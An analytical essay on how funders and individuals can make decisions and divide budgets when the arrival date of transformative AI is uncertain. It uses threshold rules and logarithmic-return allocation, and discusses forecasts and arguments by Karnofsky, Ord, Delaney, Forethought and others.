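Some people deny that weak evidence can justify a single number. They would say only that the probability lies between 25% and 45%, without treating any value in that range as more likely than another. With b = 3c, the average gain from acting lies between −0.25c and 0.35c, so the rule p > c/b doesn't determine whether to act. They need another rule, and the usual candidates give different answers.

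- **Maximin** chooses the action whose worst average result is best. Acting could average −0.25c, while doing nothing gives zero, so the foundation should do nothing.
- **Minimax regret** chooses the action that could fall least far behind the better alternative. Acting could turn out worse than doing nothing by 0.25c, and doing nothing could turn out worse than acting by 0.35c, so the foundation should act.

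In a yes-or-no choice like this one, minimax regret always leads to the same decision as using the midpoint of the probability range. A critic of single probabilities who uses this rule therefore acts as if the probability were 35%.

Maximin depends on what the foundation counts as a loss. Suppose the programme works like insurance, costing c for certain and preventing harm worth 3c if transformative AI arrives by 2036. Doing nothing leaves an expected loss between 0.75c and 1.35c. Because the worst case, 1.35c, is more than c, maximin now favours acting, even though the cost, benefit and probabilities are the same as before. Defenders of expected value see this as a reason to distrust maximin, while supporters of maximin can answer that preventing a disaster differs from missing a gain.

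Another response is to look for an action that is worth taking at every probability in the range. A pilot programme that costs 0.2c and would produce a benefit of 0.9c has a threshold of 22%, so its expected benefit exceeds its cost throughout the range from 25% to 45%. But at 45% its expected net gain is only about 0.2c, compared with 0.35c for the full programme.

### The 10% floor

When the threshold is low, a lower bound on the probability can be enough to decide. Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy planned to make risks from advanced AI a major priority that year. In a follow-up post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he gave the chance of transformative AI within 20 years as "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". Coefficient Giving's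 *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* still includes the 2016 argument for a chance above 10% in the background to its first AI grants.

Both floors are useful because they support different actions. If the benefit is 200 times the cost, the threshold is 0.5%, and the more secure floor of 1% is enough. If the benefit is 20 times the cost, the threshold is 5%, and the funder has to rely on the less secure floor of 10%. If the benefit is only five times the cost, the threshold is 20%, which is above both floors, so the funder needs an actual estimate of the probability.

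A large disagreement between forecasts can matter less to a decision than a small one. *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky's 2021 summary of the evidence, includes two estimates of the probability of transformative AI. Tom Davidson's uses only how long people have been trying to build it, how much they have invested and the fact that they have not succeeded. It gives 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Cotra's, based on biological anchors, gives about 15% by 2036 and 80% by 2100. If an action is worth taking only when the probability is at least 10%, the 60-point disagreement about 2100 doesn't affect the decision, because both estimates are above the threshold, but the seven-point disagreement about 2036 does, because the threshold lies between them.

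Karnofsky also addressed readers who find this too strange and would rather wait until hundreds of experts agree, as they do about climate change. He accepted that the discussion was small and insular but gave three reasons to act anyway. First, transformative AI might arrive before there is a field with that many experts, and every year of preparation is valuable. Second, taking the idea seriously in public is the best way to attract experts who could refute it. Third, someone who always waits for consensus will never act early on an important problem, even when the evidence is there.

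His first reason is the loss from delay in the earlier calculation, and it is strong when b is many times c. The second is more unusual because it treats acting as a way to get information. It works only if the people who act would change course after a good rebuttal, which is easier to promise than to do once an organisation has hired staff for the purpose.

A low threshold also has a drawback. If b is 1,000 times c, the threshold is 0.1%, and a careful reader's estimate will usually stay above that because any model might be wrong. No forecast could then rule out the action, so the debate has to be about b, and whether this programme would really make so large a difference.

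### When a new forecast would change nothing

In his 2022 Astral Codex Ten review, Scott Alexander found Cotra's dates close to what he already believed. He also considered moving towards Yudkowsky's earlier dates and asked what he would then do differently. He supposed he would be more frightened than he already was.

The only practical difference Astral Codex Ten considers is whether to favour safety research that would produce results in five years or research that would take 30. Alexander thought this hardly mattered, because funders did not have long lists of promising programmes to choose between. Anyone with a good programme of either kind could get hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. He conceded that an earlier date might redirect a little talent, which could make the question worth Open Philanthropy's time, though not his or his readers'.

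In the terms used here, Alexander's argument is that money was so plentiful that c was small for any good programme. Both kinds of research were therefore worth funding under every forecast date anyone seriously proposed. The argument weakens when money is scarce, and FTX's collapse later that year removed one of the field's large funders. It was always weaker for researchers' time than for money, because a researcher can't spend the same years on both programmes.

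Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, reaches a similar conclusion, though she is much more alarmed. She argues that the risk of an AI catastrophe has clearly been too high and too near for years, so people should work on solutions. She favors an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models, which she thinks makes sense whether AI progresses quickly or slowly. If every small change in a forecast would upset a plan, she thinks the plan is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. She has also seen people abandon promising projects that would peak in 2029, then spend months looking for faster ones that turn out to be worse.

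A respondent agreed with Elmore that people plan too much around a single median date but denied that everyone already knows enough. The respondent argued that many officials who might make the most important decisions don't expect dramatic AI progress within a decade, and that forecasts with some evidence behind them have helped get their attention. Elmore answered that forecasts invite quibbling about details and frighten newcomers without helping them act.

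Her argument is sound for a campaigner whose threshold is far below any probability she would consider. A government deciding whether to impose a pause has a far larger c, because a pause could delay valuable technology as well as dangerous technology. A probability that justifies the campaign may therefore be too low to justify the pause.

### Acting on a flawed model

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which titotal published in June 2025, ends by arguing that the model's technical faults matter mainly because people have based "life decisions" on what it calls a shoddy toy model. Physicists, titotal wrote, normally want a model to have a strong theoretical justification or to match existing data before anyone acts on it, and this one met neither condition. The critique advised choosing plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty and avoiding actions that would go badly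 wrong if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

The AI Futures Project replied that nobody can avoid decisions that depend on AI timelines. For example, a person choosing whether to go to law school would pay a lot now for a benefit spread over a career. They would be assuming that transformative AI is far away if they ignored it, and that it may be near if they refused every large commitment. Without a flawed model, people would have to rely on intuition, or "vibes", and the modellers think modelling plus intuition is better than intuition alone.

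Lifland imagines a student who sees a 10% chance of AGI during law school and decides to go anyway. A simple version of the threshold rule supports the same choice. If the degree is worth three times its cost in an ordinary career and nothing if AGI arrives first, it is worth taking unless the chance of AGI arriving first exceeds 67%. Counting AGI that arrives soon after graduation would raise that chance, but the student's 10% estimate could be much too low and the choice would still be correct.

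The same test applies to faults in the model. Repairs cut its probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. For anyone who took the model's output at face value, this changed the right choice only for actions with thresholds between those two figures. Someone with a 10% threshold would have made the same choice with either version.

But a bad model can leave people worse off than no model. One commenter on titotal's critique gave the example of *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that politicians used to justify austerity in the 2010s. The paper became much less convincing after critics corrected a spreadsheet error. Another example was the economist Paul Samuelson's prediction that Soviet output would overtake American output.

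Extra information can't lower the expected result for someone who gives it the right weight, because that person can always ignore it, but it can do harm when given too much weight. Suppose a reader's own estimate is 20%, a model gives 55%, and acting is worthwhile only above 33%. If the right weight for the model is 10%, the combined estimate is 23.5% and the reader should not act. A reader who gives the model half the weight reaches 37.5% and acts, at an expected loss of about 0.3c.

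The two sides differ mainly over how much to trust the model. The AI Futures Project says it never asked anyone to trust the model completely, and that it adjusts the output itself using other evidence. titotal complains that a vivid story and professional-looking charts led readers to trust the model far more than they should. Both can be right, since the AI Futures Project is describing how a careful person should use a model, and titotal is describing how people actually used this one.

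Another commenter, Gregory Lewis, suggested as a compromise that readers consult a wide set of models, including some in which progress slows or stops, and give AI 2027's very little weight. Ben West had asked which better models titotal would use, and titotal had declined to offer one, arguing that precise yearly forecasts would only encourage overconfidence. West still wanted to know whether any existing model met titotal's standard.

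Lifland largely agreed with the advice about robust plans but thought it was hard to follow without at least a rough distribution of dates. Extreme uncertainty could mean giving AGI an equal chance of arriving in each of the next 1,000 years, which puts the probability of AGI within a decade at 1%. It could also mean giving some weight to the much shorter timelines of people at AI companies. If an action is worth taking only when that probability is at least 5%, it isn't justified under the first interpretation but may well be under the second.

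Someone who works on AI governance also objected in 2025 that robust plans may not exist in that field. A person who expects AGI within a few years might go straight into state politics, while one who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise inside a federal agency. Doing half of each could be worse than either. The writer also argued that doing nothing is itself a bet, and that most people react too little to AI. The writer thought saving less for a few years or postponing a family was a reasonable hedge that would do no permanent harm.

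That last judgement overlooks that postponing a family can be irreversible. But reversibility is a good test of how far to rely on a weak model. If someone can abandon an action after a year, c is only the cost of that year, so the threshold for trying it is low. An action that can't be undone risks the whole cost from the start, so the same forecast may justify a trial but not a permanent commitment.

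## Dividing effort when the date stays uncertain

A decision threshold suits a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to fund a programme. But a foundation with $10 million for AI safety can also divide the money between work that would help if transformative AI arrives within five years and work that takes longer to produce results. The best division changes gradually with the forecast, so there is no single probability at which the foundation should switch from one to the other.

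### How probability sets the share

Spending on any kind of work usually has diminishing returns, because funders take the best opportunities first. A simple way to model this is with logarithmic returns, where each doubling of funding adds the same benefit. An extra dollar then does half as much good once an area has twice as much funding.

Let p be the probability that transformative AI arrives early, and x the share of the budget that goes to early work. Suppose for now that early work helps only if AI arrives early, and late work only if it arrives late. The leverage of a period is how much a unit of effort achieves if AI arrives then. If k is the leverage of early work relative to late work, the expected benefit is

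p × k × ln(x) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − x)

A little more money for early work adds benefit at the rate pk/x, and a little more for late work adds it at the rate (1 − p)/(1 − x). If one rate is higher, the foundation gains by moving money there, so the best division makes them equal:

x = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

By the same reasoning, when there are more than two periods, each one's share of the budget is proportional to its probability times its leverage. If leverage is the same in every period, each period's share equals its probability. Raising the forecast for one period from 40% to 50% then moves ten percentage points of the budget to it, or $1 million out of $10 million.

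| Chance of early arrival | Early share, equal leverage | Early share, leverage of 2 | Early share, leverage of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 31% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | 46% | 63% |
| 40% | 40% | 57% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 80% |

With a leverage of 4, raising the probability from 10% to 20% shifts 19 percentage points of the budget, while raising it from 40% to 50% shifts only 7. High leverage makes the division more sensitive to changes in small probabilities and less sensitive to changes in middling ones.

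Getting the share of money for early work roughly right matters far more than refining it. If the right share is 30% and the foundation spends 40%, the result is as bad as losing about 2% of its budget and dividing the rest correctly. If it spends only 2% on early work, the result is as bad as losing 44%.

This also reduces how much a better forecast is worth. In the earlier yes-or-no example, learning whether the right probability was 25% or 45% was worth up to $1.25 million on a $10 million programme. For a $10 million budget divided by this rule, with equal leverage, the same information is worth about $220,000, because a 35% share is reasonable under either estimate.

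The best split depends on how quickly returns diminish. If they don't diminish, the foundation should put everything into the period with the higher product of probability and leverage, so the decision again depends on a threshold. If benefit grows with the square root of spending, the shares are proportional to the squares of those products, and a period with a 20% probability gets only 6% of the money.

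Other people's spending matters too, because the rule gives the best shares for the whole field. Suppose other funders already spend $60 million on early work and $40 million on late work, and leverage is equal. A foundation adding $10 million should put all of it into late work if the probability of early arrival is below about 55%, and all of it into early work if the probability is above about 64%. A small funder may therefore learn more from finding out how others divide their spending than from another forecast.

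### Ord's broad timelines

In a 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that forecasters should spread their probability over a wide range of dates and plan for all of it, rather than try to decide whether timelines are short or long. He is forecasting AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with people's, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for this transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away.

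One of his reasons is that well-informed people persistently disagree. A forecaster with a narrow distribution has to believe that equally capable colleagues almost never see the matter more clearly, although by definition they should about half the time. His other reason is that many of those colleagues have wide distributions themselves, as Kokotajlo does for AI that matches leading specialists.

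Ord breaks down Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term. The table applies the allocation rule to these probabilities, first with equal leverage in every term and then with twice the leverage in the current term.

| Arrival during | Probability | Share of $10 million, equal leverage | Share with double leverage in the current term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current term | 28% | $2.8 million | $4.4 million |
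| The next term | 35% | $3.5 million | $2.7 million |
| The term after that | 13% | $1.3 million | $1.0 million |
| Any later term | 24% | $2.4 million | $1.9 million |

Someone who planned only for the next term because it is the most likely would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one. The probabilities also go out of date quickly. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) says he recorded a video about why experts had moved to later dates, but opinion was shifting again by the time he published it.

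Ord also uses his distribution to judge projects that take years. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have an impact, including the time to plan, sell, write and publish it and for people to read it. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He once thought there was no time left for another book, but now considers that argument much weaker than it seemed.

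If the chance of arrival within five years is 20%, the book beats a project that would pay off at once when its benefit is more than 1.25 times as large. If the chance is 50%, its benefit must be more than twice as large. Choosing between these forecasts therefore changes the decision only when the benefit is between 1.25 and 2 times as large. Ord says in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin 2026) that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value, but that an advantage of 10 or 100 times would easily outweigh the loss.

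Such large advantages usually come from growth. Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. But we can't tell from one success how often such projects work, and many organisations stop growing early. Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

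### The case for concentrating on early dates

One commenter on Forethought's essay agreed with Ord that forecasts should spread probability over a wide range of dates, but thought most people should still focus on early ones. The commenter gives a 25% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. These probabilities are higher than Ord's, but they are for a milestone that would probably come before the one Ord forecasts, so the two forecasts differ less than they appear to.

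The commenter mainly argues that work aimed at early arrival has more leverage. Few people are working on the problem now, so each one adds more. Work is easier to design for a world that still resembles today's, and early arrival is riskier, so there is more risk to remove. The commenter also expects people to think more practically about problems they may face soon.

Early work should get half the budget when pk equals 1 − p, so its leverage k has to be (1 − p)/p. With Ord's figure of 20% for the next five years and 80% for later, early work needs four times the leverage of late work. At 30% it needs 2.3 times the leverage, and at 50% it needs no advantage. Someone who accepts Ord's probabilities and still wants to spend most of the money on early work is assuming that early work has more than four times the leverage of late work.

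In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney weighs a similar list of reasons and suggests focusing on the 30th percentile of one's timeline distribution, the date by which AI has a 30% chance of having arrived. If half the effort should go to dates before that point, early dates must have about 2.3 times the leverage of later ones. Delaney calls the suggestion very simplistic and says that in theory people should weight their impact at each date by that date's probability.

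One of Delaney's reasons could justify a larger ratio. If AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe overall, most of the danger may come from unusually early arrival, and half of the total risk might come from arrival before the 20th percentile date. Arrival before that date would then be four times as risky, on average, as arrival after it. But Delaney notes that the argument can reverse for someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely, because the best hope may then be a late arrival, and preparing for one may do more good.

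The commenter also argues that early work stays useful if AI arrives late, while late work is less useful if AI arrives early. Let p be the chance of early arrival and t the fraction of an early project's value that survives a late arrival. If both kinds of work have the same funding and leverage, another dollar for early work is worth p + (1 − p)t, compared with 1 − p for late work. At a 20% chance of early arrival, early work is better only if t is above 75%. At 30%, t must be above 57%, and at 50%, any t above zero is enough.

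Another reader, replying to the same argument under Forethought's essay on LessWrong, doubted that early work is harmless if the date is late. The reader argued that Anthropic and similar companies use the possibility of early arrival to justify building the most advanced AI themselves, which pushes the whole field forward. The answer was that the advice wasn't meant for AI companies' employees, who can't change what those companies do. The reader replied that the advice also affects people who fund or support such companies in the hope of reducing risk. The disagreement is about whether t is positive or negative. Safety research that anyone can use later has a positive t, while an action that brings the dangerous date closer may have a negative one.

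Early warnings that turn out to be wrong can also do harm. Ord worries that when a widely publicised year passes without incident, people will dismiss everyone who mentioned it, even those who presented it only as a possibility. If transformative AI then arrives in 2035, the people who had prepared for it may have less influence than they have now.

Ord and his critics also disagree about how the field divides its effort today. He thinks governments give too little attention to early arrival, but he suspects, without being sure, that people already working on AI safety may be betting on it rather than hedging. Another commenter on Forethought's essay argued that they hedge poorly even against early dates, because too few of them work on delaying AI and many study problems that research can't solve in time. Delaney suggests measuring how much effort currently goes to each date. That measurement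 could be enough for a small funder to decide which dates to prioritize, even if nobody changed their forecast.

### Forethought's estimate of leverage

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares what effort achieves in three scenarios, setting aside how likely each one is. In these scenarios, AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The analysis also takes into account that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to go well, a factor that the usual case for early dates leaves out.

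value of reducing takeover risk = reduction in risk × value of the future without a takeover

Mia Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the second term by multiplying the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and avoiding later failures of reflection or bargaining. Taylor's estimates were 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. MacAskill's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043.

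The two sets of figures differ by a factor of three to five, but they imply similar leverage because leverage depends only on ratios. The future is 29% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario by Taylor's figures, and 54% more valuable by MacAskill's. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

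Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would meet this condition. Funders probably wouldn't, because few new projects could make good use of tens of billions of dollars by 2027. By 2035, funders would have had time to build organisations and might be able to pay for many AI researchers. For work that aims to improve the future after the danger of takeover has passed, the analysis favours 2045, mainly because civilisation is more likely to survive to benefit from it.

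The division of effort then depends on how likely early arrival is. Suppose it has a 20% chance and the 2035 figures hold for all later dates. To justify an equal share of effort, early work would need to reduce takeover risk by about five or six times as many percentage points as late work. If early and late arrival were equally likely, 1.3 to 1.5 times as many would be enough.

The estimates are weak evidence for any precise division. Taylor and MacAskill describe some of their inputs as "illegible guesses" and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the future look best if AI arrives early. They rate arrival in 2045 lower in large part because they assume China would have more control over advanced AI by then. They consider the two-part formula more important than its numbers, and it corrects an omission in arguments based only on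 risk.

Growth is also a reason to spend some money later. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10% to 25% a year. At 10%, resources grow 1.6-fold in five years. If there is a 20% chance that they will then come too late, their expected value is still 1.3 times what it would be if they were spent immediately, provided they are equally useful at either time. With a 50% chance of being too late, the ratio is 0.8 at 10% growth and 1.5 at 25%.

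*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* models how fast AI safety donors as a group should spend their money. Even with an aggressive timeline, the best spending rate in the model never exceeds 5% a year. The paper describes the model as incorrect but suggests it might still be right in the ways that matter.

### Assuming the convenient date

Some people treat a wide distribution as a reason to carry on as usual. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander describes this fallacy as arguing that nobody can predict what will happen, and therefore everything will be fine. He says people argued this way about AI timelines for years, until AI progressed faster than most of them had expected.

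Alexander's post is mainly a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that predictions of disaster from AI should not carry much weight because nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology. Alexander looks for a stronger version of this argument. One version he considers is that disaster must be unlikely because it is only one of many possible outcomes. He replies that the number of outcomes depends on how finely someone divides them, so a person could make any result look improbable by listing more alternatives to it.

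The same problem affects Alexander's own suggestion that someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it a 50% probability. "AI arrives before 2035", "AI arrives between 2035 and 2050" and "AI arrives after 2050" can't each have a 50% chance, so a planner needs some evidence about dates, even if it supports only a wide distribution.

In Forethought's essay, Ord compares the mistake to that of a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting within a year, but acts as if it won't because the experts also think it may well not erupt. If returns are logarithmic, a town that spends 1% of its safety budget on preparing for an eruption this year, when it should spend 20%, does as badly as one that divides its budget properly but has a third less to spend.

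*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* adds that different dates call for different precautions. If a volcano erupts within a year, a nearby town has no time to build earthworks to divert the lava, so it needs an evacuation plan. If the eruption is ten years away, the earthworks may save the town, but only if the builders start before anyone knows the date.

An early date can also be convenient to believe in. A company that wants to build advanced AI quickly can point to the chance that someone else will soon build it first, and a person who dislikes slow institutional work can decide there is no time for it.

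### Waiting for a clearer answer

Ord thinks the uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive probably won't resolve until it is about to arrive. Governments that postponed a decision until forecasters agreed would then have time only for crude responses, even though waiting seems more responsible than picking a date.

Under his own distribution, a planner would learn little just by waiting. It gives about a 20% chance of arrival by 2031 and 50% by 2038, which leaves 30% for the years between. If 2031 comes without transformative AI, and nothing else has changed his mind, the probability for the years from 2031 to 2038 rises from 30% to 37.5%. Five years of waiting would then justify moving less than a tenth of the budget. New evidence about AI progress could justify a larger shift, but a planner can act in the meantime and still respond to that evidence.

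Delaney makes a better case for delaying some of the work. Switching from preparing for an early date to preparing for a late one is easier than the reverse, because a late date leaves time to make a new plan. A funder could therefore concentrate on urgent work now and turn to slower work later. This approach fails for work that has to happen in sequence. If an organisation grows 25% a year and starts five years late, it will always be a third of the size it would have been had it started on time, and money can't easily make up the difference at the end.

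### Actions that help at most dates

Some work is useful whenever AI arrives. Delaney thinks American government policy matters for nearly any arrival date, while internal policy at AI companies can matter even if AI arrives very early, and Chinese domestic policy matters more if it arrives later. A reader of Delaney's post proposed a table with a row for each action, a column for each arrival date, and a rough estimate of leverage in each cell. An action that scores well in every column would be especially attractive to someone very unsure of the date.

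Work that is useful whenever AI arrives is usually less valuable than work suited to the actual date. Suppose a person can choose among three kinds of work: one worth 10 if AI arrives early and nothing if it arrives late, one worth 10 if it arrives late and nothing if early, and one worth 6 either way. If early and late arrival are equally likely, each specialised option has an expected value of 5, so the flexible work is better. If the chance of early arrival is 20%, specialising in late arrival has an expected value of 8, which is 2 more than the flexible work.

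A group can instead have half its members specialise in each date, so that they average 5 whenever AI arrives. Flexible work worth 4 at either date is therefore worse for the group, even though it removes all the uncertainty for each member. Ord prefers specialisation for this reason, since someone should prepare for each plausible period but no individual has to prepare for all of them. He adds that people may avoid a long project because they would feel foolish if AI made it obsolete, but that this feeling doesn't make the project a bad choice.

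Each member should focus on the dates for which they have the greatest relative advantage. Delaney would have people in AI companies and important government posts focus on very early dates and high-school students on later ones, even if they all hold the same forecast.

Slow work may also lose less from an early arrival than these figures assume. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand unfinished research agendas to AI systems. Without such agendas, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. If an unfinished project kept a quarter of its value, a 50% chance of early arrival would reduce its expected value by 37.5% instead of 50%. But the AI would have to be capable and trustworthy enough to continue the work, and there would have to be enough time to use the results.
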